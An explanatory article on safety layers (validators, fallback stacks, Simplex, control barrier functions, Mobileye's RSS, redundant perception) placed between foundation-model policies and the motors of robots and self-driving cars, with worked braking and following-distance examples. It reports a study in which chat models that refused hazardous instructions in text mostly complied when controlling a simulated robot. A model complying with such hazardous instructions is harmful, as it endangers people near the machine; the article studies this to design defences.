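# Conventional safety layers around foundation-model robots and self-driving cars

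## What a safety layer does and why companies add one

A safety layer is any component of a robot or self-driving car that is separate from the model choosing the machine's actions and can check, limit, replace or stop that model's output. Factory robots had emergency stops and speed limits long before neural networks controlled them. Over the past few years, companies have begun to run cars and robots on large neural networks that gained much of their knowledge from text and pictures on the internet, and many of these companies keep a separate safety layer between the network and the motors.

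### The model behind the layer

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Robotics mostly uses vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. When engineers build a robot or driving model from such a network, they call the network the backbone. The policy is the component that turns sensor input into actions or a planned trajectory, which is a path with timing. A policy that has a vision-language backbone and outputs robot or vehicle actions is a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

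Developers commonly take a pretrained vision-language model, add an "action head" that outputs movements, and train the result to imitate recorded robot demonstrations, according to *FoveaVLA* (2026). Later models followed the example of RT-2, a Google model from 2023. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, RT-2's developers continued training an internet-pretrained model on robot trajectories and had it output actions in the same format as words.

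An overlapping term in driving is "end-to-end". NVIDIA, which sells driving computers and software to carmakers, contrasts end-to-end driving, in which one model turns sensor input into a trajectory, with modular systems, in which separate components detect objects, predict traffic and plan a path. An end-to-end model may be built on a language model, which gives it internet pretraining, or it may have learned from driving data alone.

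### One control cycle

*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle on a real two-armed robot that has to plug in a charger. A backbone of 552 billion parameters processes camera images of the scene together with the written instruction and produces a long list of numerical features, not text. The action head uses those features and the robot's joint state to refine random noise, in four steps, into an "action chunk", a short run of consecutive movements. In one of the simulated test suites, a chunk holds 16 steps, and the robot carries out eight before the policy plans again. On the charger task, going from observation to chunk took a median of 384 milliseconds.

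A controller converts the requested actions in the chunk into motor commands, using feedback from the joints, and the actuators apply those commands to the body. New camera images then start the next cycle. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) uses this cycle to organise its survey of the field.

A safety layer usually sits between the chunk and the motors. Suppose the chunk would carry the gripper into the edge of the table. The layer receives the proposed movements, the current joint positions and perhaps a reading from its own sensor. It compares these with its limits, then passes the movements on, alters them or refuses them. Its position matters partly because a simple check near the motors can run many times while the policy produces one chunk. During the 384 milliseconds the policy spends on a chunk, no newer image can affect that chunk, and a hand moving at half a metre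 per second covers about 19 centimetres. The order is the same in a car, but the trajectory covers several seconds of road and the final commands go to the steering, brakes and drive.

### Forms of safety layer

A validator accepts or rejects a whole proposed trajectory. If a car's model proposes a left turn when the gap in oncoming traffic is too short, the validator rejects it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a validator in the company's robotaxis that checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

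When a validator rejects a plan, the car still needs a way to drive safely. A fallback stack is a second, usually simpler system that takes over. In the left-turn case, it might be a rule-based planner that can do little more than brake smoothly and hold the lane. *Physical AI* (2026), a different survey from Gao's with the same main title, recommends that, where the hazard analysis justifies it, developers add an independent supervisor that can restrict commands or transfer control.

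Safety filters work on single actions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) breaks a filter into three parts: a fallback policy that keeps the machine within a set of safe states, a monitor that decides whether a proposed action would preserve safety, and an intervention scheme that overrides the action when it would not. Some schemes leave the policy alone until the machine reaches the boundary of the safe set and then switch to the fallback, which makes them small fallback stacks. In the narrower and more common sense a safety filter makes the smallest correction that will do. Every cycle it solves

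minimise ‖u − u_task‖² over u, subject to the safety condition at the current state,

where u_task is the action the policy asked for and u is the action the motors get. If the policy asks an arm to approach a wall at 0.5 metres per second, and at the present distance the condition allows only 0.2, the filter sends 0.2 and leaves any sideways motion as it was.

A limiter, which is cruder, caps force, speed, torque or energy regardless of the policy's output and needs no information about the surroundings. For example, a cap on the current in a gripper's motor stops the fingers from squeezing a person's hand beyond a set force. Google DeepMind (2025) lists limits on contact force among the "classic" safety measures of robotics, along with collision avoidance and keeping a mobile robot stable.

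An emergency stop brings the machine to a safe state, which it can enter and hold without unreasonable risk. Cutting the power and applying the brakes is usually enough for an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid would fall over. Agility Robotics therefore gave its humanoid Digit a category 1 stop, in which the actuators keep their power until the robot has come to rest without falling, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a test cell around another humanoid, the Unitree G1, in which a safety controller sends the robot a stop message instead of cutting its power.

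The model itself can also trigger a stop. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's newest robot reasoning model can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that a similar feature in the previous generation "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### What "safety-rated" means

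A safety integrity level is a grade for how reliable a safety function must be. It is used in functional safety, the discipline of keeping the risk from malfunctions acceptably low. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, distinguishes functional safety from physical safety, which concerns harmful contact, and behavioural safety, which concerns unsafe decisions in an open world.

For machinery, ISO 13849-1 uses five performance levels. According to IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, designers determine the required level from how serious the injury could be, how often and how long people are exposed to the hazard, and whether someone could still get out of the way. They then have to show that the safety function attains that level through the quality of its parts, its self-tests and its tolerance of faults. The failure probabilities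 below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*; the right-hand column converts them into years of continuous running.

| Performance level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour | Roughly one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
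| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Cars have a comparable scale under the standard ISO 26262, from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest.

A performance level d grade means that a stop function very rarely fails to stop the machine when triggered. The grade doesn't measure whether the robot should have been doing the task or how good its policy is. IFA also points out that safety-related parts reduce risk only if the designers defined the safety function correctly. The hourly probability covers random hardware failures. Design and software mistakes count as systematic faults, which the standard addresses through rules for developing and testing the system. A neural network's misjudgement seems much closer to a systematic fault than to a random hardware failure such as a worn-out relay.

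The remaining worry is common-cause failure, in which one fault, such as overheating or a short circuit, disables two channels meant to back each other up. ISO 13849-1 requires engineers to score their countermeasures for the more demanding designs, and the pass mark is 65 points out of 100. Common-cause failure can also occur when a policy and its validator share a camera, because a smeared lens can cause errors in both.

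### What a policy inherits and what it learns later

Inherited behaviour is what a robot or driving model does because of its backbone's pretraining rather than its later training on robot or driving data. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the usual stages, in which a model first gains visual concepts, world knowledge and the ability to follow instructions from internet data, then trains on robot demonstrations. A robot policy learns from those demonstrations how a particular gripper closes, and a driving policy learns from driving data how hard to brake on a given approach or how traffic merges.

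World knowledge is the most familiar thing these systems inherit from foundation models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle on fire ahead with clear lanes beside it. The car has room to pass, but the part of Waymo's system that draws on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

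A robot model also inherits some of its ability to read scenes from its backbone. Yu and colleagues froze each backbone, trained the same design of action head on the same demonstrations, and varied only the backbone. With ten demonstrations per task, the 552-billion-parameter backbone succeeded in 87.8% of trials on one simulated suite, while a 2-billion-parameter backbone with fifty demonstrations reached 85.6%. When they altered the objects and scenes, success fell to 45.1% for the large backbone and to 31.3% at best for the smaller ones. On the real charger task, the large backbone succeeded in nine of ten trials, against four of ten for a smaller one. Most of that gain came in aligning and inserting the plug, a step that might seem to depend only on robot data. Ten trials is a small sample, though, and a larger backbone did not always do better. On the altered scenes, a 32-billion-parameter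 backbone did worse than a 2-billion-parameter one from the same family.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the same models may comply when they control a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models on hazardous instructions. The models refused 73% of the time in text, but only 18 to 25% of the time when controlling a simulated robot. None of the seven was a VLA fine-tuned on robot data, so robot training could not have caused the drop.

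Robot training can weaken the link further. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs harmless tasks with dangerous ones that need nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray and putting it on a cooktop. The cooktop is a semantic hazard because the danger depends on what the objects are, so a rule about distance, speed or force would miss it. The researchers fine-tuned four VLAs only on the harmless tasks, and as the models got better at those, they also got better at the dangerous ones.

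It is not always possible to tell which stage of training produced a given behaviour. The stages are fairly easy to separate when the backbone is frozen. In RT-2 and many later models, however, developers also trained the backbone's weights on robot data, so an error could come from either stage or from the later stage overwriting what the model learned in the earlier one.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

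A company might add a safety layer because it doubts the backbone in particular, because it doubts any learned component, because certification or liability would require the layer anyway, or because it wants the model to make judgments and rules to enforce physical limits. It may have all four reasons, and an emergency stop button is compatible with each of them. An outsider can therefore learn little about a company's reasons from the presence of a layer, and more from which machines have one, what it checks, and whether it changes when the backbone does.

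Companies may add a safety layer because they doubt the backbone, and what engineers say gives this explanation some support. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* adds that in traffic such models have long and unpredictable response times, misjudge where objects are, and miss or invent objects. If doubt about the backbone is the main reason, we would expect a company to add a layer or tighten its existing one when it moves from a policy trained only on driving data to one with a language backbone. Rivals without such a backbone would need less. We would also expect the checks to target the backbone's known faults, for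 instance by comparing the objects it reports with lidar or by screening actions for semantic hazards, and to loosen as backbones improve on those points.

One reason to add a safety layer is doubt about learned components in general, which applies equally to networks never trained on text. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper with co-authors at Amazon and NVIDIA, argue that catastrophic failures are scarce in training data and that statistical learning objectives fit badly with hard physical constraints. Control theorists proposed safety layers on similar grounds well before VLAs existed, for example in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). If this is the reason for the layer, the same one should be used whether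 or not a policy has a pretrained backbone, and it should stay in place when engineers change the backbone. It should also contain little machine learning, since a learned checker would raise the same doubt.

Certification and liability can be reasons to add a safety layer whatever model the machine uses. Under European machinery law, as IFA sets it out, a designer first assesses the machine's hazards as if it had no protective measures, then has to reduce every risk that is too high. For cars, NVIDIA reads ISO 26262 as requiring Level 2 systems, which a human supervises, to detect failures and return control to the driver. Level 4 systems, which drive without a human within set conditions, must on its reading keep operating safely until they reach a minimal-risk condition. If these obligations explain why companies add safety layers, machines with hand-written controllers should have the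 same safety functions at the same integrity levels. The layers should vary with the country, the type of product and the level of automation, but hardly at all with the choice of model. They should also do little more than is required, and be minimal on laboratory robots that no customer will use.

A company can have reason to divide the work between a model and a safety layer without particularly distrusting the model. Kim and colleagues observe that a physical safety filter cannot infer from context that handing over a knife is dangerous, while a semantic reasoner cannot enforce limits in real time to prevent collisions. Google DeepMind divides the work this way in its robotics, connecting its reasoning model to low-level controllers specific to each robot body. If this explanation is right, safety layers should deal with distance, speed, force and balance and leave meaning to the model,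 with no second, independent check on its semantic judgement. Companies should also give models more of the semantic decisions as they improve, while keeping the same force and speed limits.

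## What a safety layer can guarantee in theory

The main theorems about safety layers depend on the layer and a model of the machine, and hardly at all on the policy, so they hold whether the policy is good or bad. Engineers can apply them without knowing what a policy inherited from its pretraining. But the theorems have conditions, and for machines that work among people, most of the difficulty is in meeting them.

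### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the 1990s, control engineers wanted to upgrade the software of running equipment without letting a faulty new version damage it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated a solution on a plasma deposition system for making semiconductors. Lui Sha, a coauthor, described the general pattern in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes the simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

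A Simplex system has an unverified complex controller, a verified simple controller, and a decision module that chooses between their commands. In a modern robot, the complex controller would be the policy and the simple one would be the fallback stack. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, where a second controller with the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within that simpler design's limits. In Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the simple controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

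The switching rule depends on which states the simple controller can recover from. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. The recoverable states are a smaller set, R, within the admissible ones. From any state in R, the simple controller can keep the machine in R indefinitely.

A delivery robot driving towards a wall at 2 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs v²/2b, or 1 metre, to stop, so any state with at least that much room is recoverable. The decision module has to act earlier because the robot keeps moving between checks. If the module checks every tenth of a second, and the policy could accelerate at 1 m/s² between checks, the robot might cover 0.205 metres, reach 2.1 m/s and then need 1.10 metres to stop. The module therefore switches to braking once the gap is below 1.31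 metres.

The guarantee follows by induction and holds however wrong the policy is. The machine starts in R. In every cycle, either the policy's command keeps the machine in R, or the simple controller takes over while it is still in R and keeps it there.

The engineers do need a correct model of the machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine moves, so that the original design no longer suits the machine. If worn brakes slow the delivery robot at only 1 m/s², it needs 2 metres to stop and the decision module switches too late. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original design also protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers run on one processor, a processor crash stops the simple controller too. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the simple controller and the decision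 module on a separate chip.

Verifying even the simple controller can be hard. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that step with checks at runtime. In one of its case studies, neural networks steering groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), designs of this type verify whole sequences of commands while the machine runs and use a stored safe plan if the check takes too long. A fallback stack can thus contain a neural network that its designers do not trust, so a learned fallback is weak evidence that they trust learned components.

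### Control barrier functions

A Simplex system takes control away from the policy entirely when it switches, whereas a safety filter changes the policy's action only as much as needed to keep the system safe. The usual mathematical tool for such a filter is the control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues survey these functions in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), and researchers have since applied them to VLAs.

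Engineers first choose a function h of the machine's state x that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. The task is then to keep h from falling below zero. Nagumo showed in the 1940s that it is enough to check the edge of the safe set: wherever h equals zero, it must not be decreasing. Ames and colleagues extend the condition to every safe state, so that the machine slows its approach before it gets to the edge:

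dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0. Far from the edge h may fall quickly, and the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing as h does. With the simple choice α(h) = γh, h can at worst decay exponentially, so it never drops below zero. For a robot arm moving towards a wall, h can be the remaining distance. If γ is 1 per second, an arm that is 0.2 metres away may approach at no more than 0.2 m/s.

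This inequality is the safety condition in the filter's minimisation, so the motors receive the permitted action closest to the policy's output. For the class of machines that Ames and colleagues consider, the inequality is linear in the action u, so the minimisation is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. If u has no limits, the solution also has a closed formula.

Braking makes it harder to choose h. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle D metres ahead at speed v, and the policy sets its acceleration u. The obvious choice, h = D, does not work because D shrinks at the rate v whatever u is at that instant. Ames and colleagues describe a way round the problem. Engineers pick a backup manoeuvre and define h as the smallest clearance the machine would reach if it began that manoeuvre now. If the manoeuvre is to brake at b, the car stops after v²/2b metres, and

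h = D − v²/2b.

Since D falls at the rate v and v changes at the rate u, dh/dt = −v − vu/b. Inserting this into the condition with α(h) = γh and solving for u gives

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

The table applies this to a car at 10 m/s with b = 4 m/s² and γ = 1 per second. The policy outputs a gentle acceleration of 1 m/s² in every case.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed | What the car does |
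|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 17.5 m | +3 m/s² | accelerates at 1 m/s², as requested |
| 22.5 m | 10 m | 0 | holds its speed |
| 20 m | 7.5 m | −1 m/s² | brakes gently |
| 12.5 m | 0 | −4 m/s² | brakes fully |

The row with h = 0 is also the edge of the recoverable set for a Simplex design with the same brakes. A filter and a switch can therefore enforce the same limit, but they differ in how early and how gradually they act.

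Ames and colleagues state the guarantee as a theorem. If h is a valid control barrier function and the resulting controller varies smoothly enough with the state, a machine that starts in the safe set stays there. If a disturbance pushes it out, the same inequality brings it back. h is valid only if, in every state the theorem covers, the machine can carry out at least one action that satisfies the inequality. The car in the example fails this condition just outside the safe set. At 12 metres it would have to brake at 4.2 m/s², but it can only brake at 4, so it hits the obstacle at 2 m/s.

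A badly chosen h can fail inside the safe set too. In an experiment with small wheeled robots, Ames and colleagues used the rule h = D − τv, which keeps a fixed time gap τ to the robot ahead. The same rule would require a car travelling at 20 m/s, exactly 1.8 seconds from a stationary vehicle, to brake at 11 m/s², more than most cars can manage. Finding any valid h is computationally difficult for robots with many joints. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* also criticizes filters for chattering, where the output flickers back and forth, and prefers Simplex for machines with little computing power.

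### A minimum following distance

A car ahead is a harder case than a stationary obstacle because it can brake as well. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed rules for such situations under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They worked at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is

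d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b_min is the gentlest braking it commits to afterwards, and b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². During the reaction time the rear car covers 10 metres, plus 0.375 metres from accelerating, and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap has to be at least 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. Two-thirds of that comes from assuming the rear car brakes half as hard as the front one. If the rear car were also certain to brake at 8 m/s², about 14 metres would be enough.

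Once the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking at b_min or harder within its reaction time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never runs into the car ahead, as long as the car ahead does not brake harder than b_max or reverse. In heavy traffic, a safety layer can calculate how fast its own car may accelerate given each nearby car, then use the lowest of these limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the rules for cars in the same lane.

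With RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes a collision, and they derive the rules from the legal duty to take reasonable care. Such a car can still be in a collision, for example if it is boxed in on a motorway and a neighbouring car swerves into it. What counts as reasonable care depends on the parameters, which they want regulators to set. If the rear car had to expect the front car to stop instantly, the required gap would grow from 43 metres to 68, and traffic could not flow normally at motorway speeds.

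In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study supported by Intel, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) confirmed the formula for ordinary situations but found a case it misses. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so a rear car with much better brakes could hit the front car while both are still moving, even though its computed stopping point is behind the front car's. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had assumed that the rear car brakes less hard, which excludes this case. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover it.

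### When no safe state is within reach

All these guarantees assume that the machine starts in a safe or recoverable state, but outside events can take it out of that state. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of a car that follows another at a correct RSS distance and then suddenly faces a stationary truck that is too close for it to stop in time. This could happen if the car ahead swerves around the truck at the last moment. With the numbers above, the 43-metre gap was sufficient because the front car needed 25 metres to stop. A stationary truck adds no stopping distance, so a rear car that brakes at 4 m/s² would hit a truck 43 metres ahead at about 14 m/s.

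Under the rules proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car may assume that the driver ahead is also keeping a safe distance. If that assumption is wrong and the driver ahead swerves to avoid a truck, the car must brake, and steer away if it can. If it still hits the truck, the rules do not hold it responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether the driver who swerved can be blamed either, since that driver's car was not part of the collision.

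Ice has a similar effect. Koopman and colleagues calculated minimum following distances for two cars at 25 m/s. If both can brake well, about 40 metres is enough, but if the rear car is on ice and the front car still has grip, the rear car needs nearly 700 metres. No one would accept a 700-metre gap on a dry summer day, so they propose dividing the operating conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, and proving safety separately in each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right region. Their scheme lets the car switch regions early, for instance by slowing before a bridge in near-freezing weather even if it has seen no ice.

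A robot may not have an easy safe state. Stopping is enough for the delivery robot, but for a humanoid mid-step, or an arm holding a pan of hot oil over someone's hand, the recoverable set depends on balance or on what the robot is carrying, and engineers have to calculate it for each case.

### Errors in perception

In the equations, D is the actual distance to the obstacle, but a car has only an estimate of it from software that is often itself a neural network. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) observes that RSS and similar checks all rely on input from a perception system. Jackson and colleagues, at MIT, the Toyota Research Institute and a Brazilian university, point out that Simplex's guarantee covers the controller, while a standard Simplex design assumes that the output of perception is correct, even though perception in a self-driving car is more complicated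 and more error-prone than control.

Small errors in a perceived position can change how a car has to respond. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car driving at 30 m/s with a stopped car 150 metres ahead. An error of 5 metres in the stopped car's position, less than 3.5% of the distance, can determine whether it appears to be in the lane or on the roadside, and so whether the approaching car has to start braking at once.

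One way to handle perception errors is to add margins. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) suggests bounding the difference between the perceived and true positions and deriving the margin from that bound. If a sensor can overestimate distance by up to 10%, a car that must stay 43 metres away has to keep a measured distance of 47.5 metres. Engineers can do the same for learned estimates. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a model that estimates the road friction under the car ahead. If the estimate is too low, the rear car would underestimate how hard the front car can brake and follow too closely, so the analysis concentrates on uncertainty in that direction. Margins work for errors with a known bound, but not when the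 system fails to detect a pedestrian, because then there is no measured distance to apply a margin to.

Another reply is to give the safety layer its own, simpler perception. Jackson and colleagues rejected this, arguing that a conventional monitor cannot meet all three of their requirements: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when necessary, and preventing collisions across a wide range of normal conditions. Their example is lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, in snow. A monitor that brakes only when a large share of the laser points come from something nearby can miss a motorcycle, but one that brakes at a smaller share will brake for snowflakes. Software that distinguishes the two would solve the problem, but would probably make the monitor too complex to verify.

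Jackson and colleagues propose making the main system prove that each action is safe. With every action, it must submit a certificate containing sensor readings that show the action to be safe. To drive straight on, it might select lidar points that cover the path ahead densely enough to rule out any obstacle above a certain size. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the main system can choose which ones to submit but cannot invent them. The monitor only has to check the certificate, which is much easier than finding the evidence. They implemented this on a model race car and formally verified the lidar checker. It is less clear whether the approach would suit an end-to-end model, which normally outputs a trajectory and no evidence. Developers would have to train the model, or build another component, to assemble the certificate. The certificate in the verified example also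 shows only that the path is physically clear.

### Shared sensors and shared encoders

Engineers often justify a safety layer by multiplying failure probabilities. If the policy and the layer fail independently, each with probability p, both fail together with probability p². For example, if each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in 10 billion.

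A common cause can make this calculation invalid. Suppose one failure in a hundred comes from something that affects both channels, such as a power fault or an object that neither recognises. Both channels then fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If every failure has a shared cause, the second channel adds no protection.

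*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a car's cameras, radar and lidar are redundant but not independent if the software must combine all of them to build an accurate picture of the world. It recommends two separate sensing systems, each capable of driving the car by itself. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise calls for an analysis of how well the sensor is separated from the guard, the part of a monitor that detects when the machine is leaving its permitted range.

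With foundation models, two channels can also share an encoder, the part of a network that converts an image into numerical features. Developers may attach both the policy and a learned validator to one encoder to save computation. If that encoder represents a pale trailer against a bright sky in the same way as open road, the policy will plan to drive through the trailer, and the validator, which receives the same features, will probably approve the plan. Training the validator further would help little, because it cannot recover information the encoder has discarded. Separate encoders would be better, although two that learned from similar internet images might still make some of the same mistakes. A lidar check that never uses the encoder's features avoids this particular problem.

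Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on diverse sensors. They propose three subsystems that use different technologies and decide by majority whether a situation is dangerous. A number c describes how far any two of them depend on each other, with c = 1 meaning independence. If each subsystem misses dangers with probability at most p and raises false alarms with probability at most p, the combined system makes a serious mistake of either type with probability at most

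6cp².

To verify that the system makes fewer than one mistake in a billion hours, they say it is then enough to test each subsystem for on the order of 100,000 hours, whereas testing the whole system would take on the order of a billion. They argue that c should be small because the sensor technologies fail differently. In bad weather, for example, a camera tends to miss objects, while lidar tends to report objects that are not there.

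This seems plausible for cameras and radar, but testing each subsystem separately measures only p, not c. If p is one in 100,000, c must be below about 1.7 to meet the target. Measuring c directly would mean observing joint failures that occur once in several billion hours, and the argument was supposed to make such testing unnecessary. Engineers therefore have to justify the value of c by reasoning about what could cause joint failures, which is easier for a camera and a radar than for two neural networks.

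*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) is more reassuring about perception. In its model, the overall risk depended mainly on how often the driving policy, including its safety monitors, failed. Making the policy more likely to fail after a perception failure barely changed that risk, because perception rarely failed and an accident required both to fail on the same hazard. The result depends on the low perception failure rate, which is an input to the model.

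### False alarms

An engineer who worries mainly about missed dangers might let any one of the three subsystems trigger the brakes. The table compares the possible rules, assuming that the subsystems err independently and that each has a one-in-100,000 chance of missing a danger and the same chance of reporting a false one.

| The car brakes if danger is reported by | It misses a real danger | It brakes for nothing |
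|---|---|---|
| any one subsystem | 1 in a million billion | 3 in 100,000 |
| at least two | 3 in 10 billion | 3 in 10 billion |
| all three | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in a million billion |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count false alarms as safety failures, because a car that brakes hard at speed for no reason may be hit from behind. Otherwise, the rule in the top row would be the obvious choice. At 20 m/s, a driver who follows the common two-second rule is 40 metres back, slightly less than the 43 metres that RSS requires for the parameters above, and many drivers keep less. A layer can therefore reduce the risk of a collision in front of the car while creating a risk of one behind it. Majority voting keeps both risks low, provided that the subsystems are independent.

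Handing control to a person instead of braking does not solve the problem. Jackson and colleagues note that people who monitor an automated system become less vigilant, so an alarm may reach a driver who is not ready to take over. Robots have similar trade-offs, since an unnecessary stop can leave a heavy load hanging over someone or throw the robot off balance.

Better monitoring of perception could reduce both kinds of error. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* combines sensor checks with checks on whether the perceived scene is plausible. When it finds an error, the planning monitor can fall back on worst-case values for the affected quantities. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) compares deterministic, probabilistic and learned ways to detect and locate faults. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam et al., 2026) pairs a monitor of the perception system's function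 with a separate anomaly monitor.

A learned monitor raises the same doubts as a learned policy. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* restricts machine learning to the sensor in its worked example, because a guard that used machine learning might be impossible to verify. A monitor can still be useful without a proof if it fails on different occasions from the policy. Its developers can then claim a measured reduction in risk, but not the kind of guarantee that Simplex and control barrier functions offer.

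### Hazards that distance does not describe

To use any of these methods, engineers have to write the hazard as a constraint on quantities available to the layer. This is straightforward for collisions and speed. It is much harder for a semantic hazard, such as a robot putting a power bank on a cooktop instead of a tray, because a function h of the arm's position and speed does not include what the arm is holding or what the surface is. A filter with that h will keep the arm from hitting the cooktop but let it put the power bank down there gently. The theorem still holds, because the arm never leaves the safe set that h defines.

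Engineers can add the missing information by labelling the cooktop as hot and the power bank as flammable, and by making the space above the cooktop a forbidden region for the power bank. The mathematics then works as before. But another system, most likely a second vision-language model, has to recognise the objects and identify the combination as dangerous. The guarantee holds only if that system does so correctly.

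RSS already depends on judgements of this kind. When a pedestrian is standing at a zebra crossing, a car with a green light may assume that the pedestrian will wait, but a car without that priority has to be ready to yield, even if the distances and speeds are the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore count semantic errors, such as misreading the colour of a traffic light, as sensing mistakes.

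Some researchers want to use what the models know to adjust the constraints. *VLM-CASE* (2026) criticises existing safety models because their parameters aren't informed by the car's surroundings as it drives, and has a vision-language model adapt the limits to the context. Koopman and colleagues suggested something similar before such models were available. When a ball rolls into the street, the car should switch to a region that permits only very low speeds, because a child may well follow. The proof covers what the car does within the region, but not the choice of region, which depends on such assumptions.

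An engineer can limit how much depends on that belief by letting the model tighten a constraint but never loosen it beyond a fixed physical limit. If the model is wrong, the car may slow down unnecessarily or miss a semantic hazard, but it still keeps the basic following distance. Letting the model shorten that distance would require much more trust in the backbone, even though the safety layer would run the same equations in both designs.

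## The safety layers in Waymo's and NVIDIA's driving systems

Waymo runs robotaxis without human drivers, and NVIDIA supplies the driving software for a Mercedes-Benz whose driver must stay alert. Neither company has published the equations or thresholds in its safety layer, but both have described the components around it, including how much influence they give to a model with a language backbone. The amount of influence is more directly relevant to trust in the backbone than whether a safety layer exists.

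### EMMA, a research model

In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Waymo fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, a small version of Google's language model, to produce a trajectory directly from camera images. The model receives video from cameras all round the car, along with plain text giving the car's recent positions and a command from the navigation system, such as "turn left". It outputs a list of coordinates in metres for the next few seconds, also as text, which other software converts into steering and acceleration. The team used ordinary text instead of special codes for positions so that the model could reuse as much of Gemini's pretraining as possible.

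Hwang and colleagues measured directly what a driving model gains from its backbone, which few papers do. They trained the network on nuScenes, a public dataset with about six hours of driving, once from random weights and once from Gemini's. Over three seconds, the planned path differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.37 metres with random weights and 0.32 with Gemini's. Further pretraining on Waymo's own driving data reduced the error to 0.29. The gains are modest, and the test is weak. Hwang and colleagues concede that a program can solve many nuScenes scenes by extending the car's past motion, and Ego-MLP, a small network that works from that motion, had an error of 0.35 metres.

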